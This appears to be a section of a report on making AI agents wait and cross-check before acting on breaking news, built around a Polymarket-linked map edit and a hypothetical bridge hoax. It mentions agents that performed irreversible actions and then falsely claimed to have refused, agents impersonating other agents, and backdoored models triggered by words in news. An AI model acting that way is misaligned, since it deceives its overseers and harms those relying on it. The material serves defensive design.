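In November 2025, an edit to a respected map showed the risk of basing a decision on one trusted source. Users of the prediction market Polymarket had bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by 15 November. According to the rules, which the website Struct reproduces, the answer was yes if any part of a particular road junction was red on the Institute for the Study of War's map by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time. The result would stand even if Russia later lost the junction.

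ISW (2025) confirmed that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to the map on the night of 15–16 November, Eastern time. The edit was gone before the next day's work began. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, the edit showed Russia in control of the junction although nothing indicated such an advance, and Polymarket paid the winners before the edit disappeared. Users had bet $1.3 million, and some stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%.

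The reason for the edit is less certain. The timing strongly suggests that somebody wanted to win the bet, but ISW did not mention gambling in its statement. Responsible Statecraft reports that ISW removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and cites one unnamed source who said the researcher had been fired. ISW did not confirm this.

Reports also differ on when the map was edited. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* says the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC (early morning in New York) on 15 November. NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) follows ISW in placing the edit overnight into 16 November. ISW's account is probably more reliable because ISW runs the map.

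According to CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk*, several of Polymarket's war bets named a second map, DeepState, but only as a backup if ISW's was unavailable. ISW's map was available but wrong, so the backup would not have helped. Comparing the two maps might have helped, although a difference does not prove tampering, because mapmakers can honestly disagree about a front line. In October, ISW had shown a Russian advance in Kupiansk that two rival maps did not.

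ISW has since begun displaying a notice while staff edit the map, warning readers not to treat it as the final assessment for the day. An agent could be set to ignore the map whenever the notice is present, but this would not protect against edits made without one.

### What a digital signature can prove

The map did come from ISW, so checking its source would not have exposed the edit. Signed provenance, a method for showing where a photograph, video or document came from, has the same limitation. Under its main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a publisher attaches a record of the file's origin and changes, called a Content Credential, and signs it with a secret digital key. Other people's software can then check the signature and detect tampering.

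Signatures could help an agent recognise impersonation. The people who copied The Daily Aus's website after the Bondi attack could not have produced the outlet's signature without its key. Signatures could also help an agent trace sources, since two articles that use the same signed photograph have at least one source in common. However, a missing signature is weak evidence against a story, because media organisations were still exploring the technology in July 2026, according to IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026).

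A report can have a valid signature and still be false. C2PA (2025) explains that its credentials do not establish whether the recorded information is true. A reporter can sign an honest mistake, and SC Media warns that an intruder who takes over a publisher's account could release false material with valid credentials. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's real account to falsely report explosions at the White House.

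A trusted label could make such a story more persuasive. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed news previews to 6,114 people and found that provenance labels made images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. This helps honest publishers, but readers might trust a hijacked account just as much.

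Models may also respond to a claimed origin that nobody has verified. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such claims changed how much weight models gave to evidence. But Metales and colleagues found that models were no more likely to accept reports that carried the names of Reuters, AP and the BBC. Since the results conflict, having separate software verify a report's signature would be safer than having the model rely on a name in the text.

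Agents have run into the same limit with their own messages. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of incidents involving autonomous agents, describes agents that began attaching checkable keys to their messages after some agents had impersonated others. The keys made it easier to trace who had made a claim, but not to tell whether the claim was true.

### Early news, colluding sources and triggers made of words

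Requiring several sources can delay or block true news, because a real event often has only one source at first. Metales and colleagues simulated a rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources. The rule accepted 50% of true claims when half of them had a single source, and 22% when 80% did. If the bridge really had collapsed, an agent following this rule might keep sending lorries towards it after the first witness had posted a photograph. The agent could instead warn a dispatcher after one report and wait for better evidence before taking costly actions.

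An attacker can also supply the second source, either by synthetic laundering, as with the Foundation to Battle Injustice, or by having two accomplices write accounts without copying each other. On the real articles, the two-source rule accepted 99% of false claims from such pairs. Removing copies lowered Phi-4's acceptance of these claims only from 62% to 61%, because there were no copies to remove. Excluding known propaganda sites would not catch accomplices who publish on sites not on the list.

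Metales and colleagues suggest looking at who owns the outlets, when they published, and whether they share mistakes. A different kind of evidence may be harder to fake, since someone who can publish three articles about the bridge cannot easily alter both the road authority's closure list and the traffic data, although the Myrnohrad edit shows that one trusted record can be changed. The operator would have to build these checks into the software, because agents often fail to search further even when they find a conflict.

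Cross-checking may protect an agent from a backdoor that activates only when the agent believes a news report. But if reading certain words is enough to activate the backdoor, cross-checking adds risk, because each extra article the agent opens could contain those words.

An operator could reduce this risk by having a separate model, with no permission to act, read the articles and return only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" to the agent. But if both models had the same backdoor, the separate model might return a false answer. A conventional program that looks up the bridge in the road authority's database has no such backdoor, and it can report whether the road is open without showing the agent any news text. This method would work only for events that somebody records in a database.

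## Making agents wait before they act on breaking news

In the first hour after someone publishes a false report of a bridge collapse, it may be the only article about the event, so an agent has nothing to check it against. Delaying the agent's action gives other people time to publish more accurate reports, as fact-checkers did within half a day of the Bondi Beach hoax. But a delay is useful only if something checks the report again when the delay ends, because otherwise the agent makes the same mistake a few hours later.

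### Forms a delay can take

The simplest form is a fixed wait. The delivery company's software could hold any order to reroute all 40 lorries, then release it after two hours if nobody had contradicted the report. The length of the wait could also depend on a measurement. For example, the software could wait longer while new articles about the bridge were still appearing. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) lists both kinds of wait.

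A company could instead delay only the actions it cannot undo. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article about halting AI agents, describes an agent that sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Reversing the trades would be slow, costly and incomplete. Drafting the orders would do no harm, so the agent would only need to wait before sending them.

An agent can also take small, reversible steps during the wait. It could divert the two lorries nearest the bridge and leave the other 38 on their routes. If the report is false, the company loses a little fuel.

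Requiring human approval makes an agent wait until somebody decides. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends it for high-stakes or irreversible actions, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. The agency also warns that people tend to trust a machine's suggestions and to stop paying attention when they receive too many approval requests. An approver who has read the same false story may approve the action immediately.

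### Why the surrounding software must enforce the wait

If an operator tells a model to wait two hours before acting on news, a backdoored model may ignore the instruction, and ordinary models don't always wait well either. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) describes a task based on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. Agents gave in earlier when they could see what other agents were doing, and more detailed instructions did not help them hold out.

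An agent's account of what it did is also unreliable. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, found that some carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

The safer arrangement is a separate program that controls the bank account or dispatch system and releases each action only after the wait. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe this division in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note, in which the agent proposes a payment and a rule-based program checks and executes it. The program should run outside the agent's own software, because Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that the approval pauses in five of six widely used agent frameworks let some actions through.

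The program should choose which actions to delay by their type, not by the model's stated reason. A backdoored agent might read the bridge story and send money to an attacker, describing the transfer as payment of an ordinary invoice. A rule that delayed every large payment to a new recipient would catch this, unlike one that delayed "actions based on news".

Once the wait ends, asking the same model to reconsider adds little protection. If the story's words triggered a backdoor in the model, a later denial of the story may not switch it off. A person or a separate program should decide whether the agent acts.

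### How long to wait

A simple calculation shows how to choose the length of a wait. All the numbers are invented. Let q be the chance that a report is false, L the cost of acting on a false report, and c the cost of each hour's delay when the report is true. Suppose a false report has a probability exp(−d/T) of remaining uncorrected after d hours, where T is the average time before a correction. The expected cost of waiting d hours is then

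qL exp(−d/T) + (1 − q)cd

The first part is the expected loss from false news, which shrinks as corrections arrive. The second is the expected cost of responding late to true news, which grows with the wait. The total is lowest when one more moment of waiting costs as much as it saves:

(qL/T) exp(−d/T) = (1 − q)c

Solving this for d gives the best wait:

d = T ln(Lq / (cT(1 − q)))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If T is 2 hours, L is $1,000,000, c is $1,000 and q is 0.02, the best wait is about 4.6 hours.

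| Wait | Expected loss from false news | Expected cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 2 hours | $7,358 | $1,960 | $9,318 |
| 4.6 hours | $1,960 | $4,553 | $6,513 |
| 12 hours | $50 | $11,760 | $11,810 |
| 24 hours | Almost $0 | $23,520 | $23,520 |

Even with the best waiting time, about one in ten false reports gets through uncorrected, and waiting a full day is worse than not waiting at all.

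The agent should act immediately when Lq is no greater than cT(1 − q), because the formula then gives a wait of zero or less. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens if each hour's delay costs more than about $10,200, as it might after a report of a gas leak, or if fewer than about one report in 500 is false.

Waiting also isn't worthwhile if corrections take more than about 20 hours on average, because the chance of one arriving in the next hour is then too small to justify the delay. The calculation only compares acting now with acting later, so in that case a company might do better to look for other evidence or not act at all.

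Taking small, reversible steps while waiting can save more than choosing a better waiting time. If diverting the nearest lorries cut the hourly cost of delay from $1,000 to $100, the best waiting time would rise to 9.3 hours and the total expected cost would fall to about $1,100, plus the cost of the diversion.

The formula's weakest assumption is that corrections arrive at a steady rate. A story that nobody is likely to check, such as the supposed capture of Volnoye, could stay uncorrected for longer than an agent could practically wait. Deliberate fakes also increase q. If q were 20%, the best wait would be 9.7 hours.

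### Giving agents different waits

If every agent waits the same length of time, they may still all act at once, only later. If 1,000 agents read the bridge story at nine o'clock and each waits five hours, they all act at two. Someone who knows the rule can publish the story five hours before they want the agents to act. The wait gives operators five hours to notice the story, but that helps only if they are looking for it.

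A badly designed wait could even make the agents act closer together in time. Suppose the software holds every action until the story has been searchable for five hours. In the earlier example of agents that search hourly, about 78% would have read the story by then, at different times, and they would all act at once. Starting each agent's wait when that agent reads the story would keep their actions spread out.

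Random waits spread the agents' actions out further. If the 1,000 agents that read the story at nine had random waits spread evenly between three and seven hours, about 250 would act in each hour from noon to four. If operators needed half an hour after the first harmful action to stop the rest, about 125 agents would have acted instead of all 1,000. In the cost example, random waits would raise the average expected cost by only about 5%, from $6,513 to $6,829.

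Ordinary software should draw the random numbers, because models are poor at choosing independently. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested groups of four agents that could not communicate. Each agent chose whether to take part in a task, and a group did best if about a third of its members took part. When all four received the same identifying number, they made the same choice in 91% of groups using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88% of groups using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the agents had chosen independently, all four would have made the same choice in about 20% of groups.

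Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently lowered these rates only to 61% and 69%. But when the researchers gave each agent its own random number, the agents followed it in all 768 answers. The experiment tested whether agents would act, not when, but agents that read the same story would similarly see the same headline and date.

Staggering can also help when the news is true. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the same researchers had agents send jobs to two simulated servers. In one test, nine agents learned that a failed server had recovered. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 and the prompt explained how the server could recover, all nine chose it every time, which left the other server idle even though the recovered one could handle only six jobs. Lorry agents from several companies might similarly send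 too many lorries down one detour after a real collapse.

### Stock market trading halts

Stock exchanges have the longest record of enforced waits. American exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020). A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Exchanges don't impose the 15-minute halts late in the afternoon.

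The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study based on detailed trading records, found that returns steadied and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile just after trading reopened, but that investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* reports that researchers generally consider halts prudent but have little evidence that halts reduce later volatility.

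Halts can also backfire if traders rush to sell before one begins, which economists call the magnet effect. Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023) quotes a mathematical model that predicts this effect. *An experimental study of circuit breakers* found that participants in laboratory markets traded earlier when the rules included a market closure. Neither closures nor temporary halts brought prices in the experiment closer to the assets' true value.

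Evidence from March 2020 conflicts on whether traders rush to act before a trading halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices fell faster as they approached the 7% threshold for a halt, while *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The second finding is stronger evidence, because prices can fall faster for many reasons other than a rush. A wait that started separately for each agent would give businesses little reason to rush, but a general freeze that began once many agents were acting might give them a reason to act before it started.

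Exchanges also had trouble deciding what should trigger a halt. According to a presentation at the Jacobs Levy Center (2023), the first halts for single stocks, in 2010 and 2011, lasted five minutes and began when a price moved 10% within five minutes. They stopped trading in large stocks too often, sometimes because of erroneous trades, and exchanges began replacing them in 2013. An agent system that paused after unusual activity could also stop too often, and an attacker might fake such activity to keep agents from working.

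The March 2020 halts followed real bad news, so they are weak evidence about false reports. The 1% fall after the Associated Press hack was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, and the rise after the false tariff report would not have triggered one because the thresholds apply only to falls. United Airlines' shares recovered after a halt and a denial, but that is a single case.

### Dispute periods

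Polymarket, the prediction market that paid out on the altered map of Myrnohrad, allows time to check facts before it settles bets. Somebody proposes a result and puts up a bond, which they lose if they are wrong. According to Polymarket, anyone then has two hours to dispute the result, and if nobody does, it stands. A dispute leads to a second proposal, and a dispute over that one leads to a vote by holders of a digital token issued by UMA, the service that settles the bets.

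Unlike a simple wait, the bond discourages careless proposals, but somebody still has to notice a mistake. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* makes this point when explaining how a bet on a baseball game was settled wrongly. A challenger usually has to risk $750 as well. In the invented example above, a two-hour wait would leave about 37% of false reports uncorrected.

UMA has since moved to let only approved parties propose results, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a newer version that also lets the length of the challenge period vary within set limits. Both changes suggest that letting anyone propose a result, followed by a fixed wait, had not been enough.

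### Search engines and developing news

Search engines can slow the spread of early reports by warning readers or withholding AI summaries. In June 2021 Google introduced a notice that suggests checking back later when a subject is changing quickly and a range of sources has not yet covered it. The notice doesn't change the results, according to Android Police's *Google Search will warn you when a topic is so fresh that* (2021), so it would not protect an agent that received only the list of results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University note that when Google introduced such banners, it did not explain when or why they appear.

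Withholding a summary is a stronger measure. In 2024, Google stated in *AI Overviews* that it aimed not to show AI summaries for hard news, meaning reports of serious current events. A Google executive repeated this in May 2025. But the ADM+S Centre studied more than 17,000 Australian search results, mainly about politics, from April to June that year and found that Google's practice was more complicated than its stated policy.

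In March 2026, Google still showed AI Overviews for only 5.38% of searches about breaking news and major headlines, compared with 60.51% of searches about health, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026).

Tobitt (2026), in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, reported on 30 July that Google was increasingly using AI to summarise breaking news. Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* explains that the summaries used to appear only some time after a story broke, which in effect gave reporters a head start. That delay probably protected some readers, since AI summaries did worse than ordinary search results in NPR's test.

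### Proposals to delay agents' actions

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would delay or interrupt agents in markets and payments. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. They also suggest cooling-off periods before transactions become final, and human review of costly transactions.

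In one example, many people's agents shop for energy in the same market. One supplier cuts its price slightly and all the agents switch to it. The supplier then raises its price and they all switch again. Delays would slow this cycle and give people time to intervene.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes automatic interventions that become stronger as the danger grows. They would start by limiting particular fast-acting agents and could end by pausing all non-essential agent activity. Such a pause would be hard to arrange across the open internet. Reid and colleagues point out that no organisation has brought the operators of different platforms together to plan one, and that an operator who triggered one might lack legal protection.

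Singapore's central bank published a framework for financial agents on 3 July 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers authorising an agent's action, sending it for human review and recording the decision before the action takes effect. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the framework is not regulatory guidance. Products such as OpenAI's Dots also rely on approval more than on timed waits.

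### What waiting costs

The most serious drawback of waiting is a slow response to a real emergency. Operators can reduce this problem by letting agents issue warnings and take other protective steps immediately, as long as those steps would do little harm if the report were false.

Competition also discourages waiting. If a trading agent waits five hours after a true report, prices will usually have moved already. Each firm therefore has a reason to shorten its own wait, even if all of them would be safer with a longer one. An exchange rule requiring everyone to wait the same amount of time would remove the advantage of acting sooner.

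Davidovic and Tourpe warn that holding a payment for human approval could leave others short of cash and weaken measures to limit financial risk. They also doubt that human reviewers can cope when many failures happen at once, which is what someone faking a trigger event would aim to cause.

Enforced waits could also subject platforms to licensing rules. According to *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick, a platform that can withhold or delay customers' money may need a money transmission licence, even if it uses that power only to prevent fraud.
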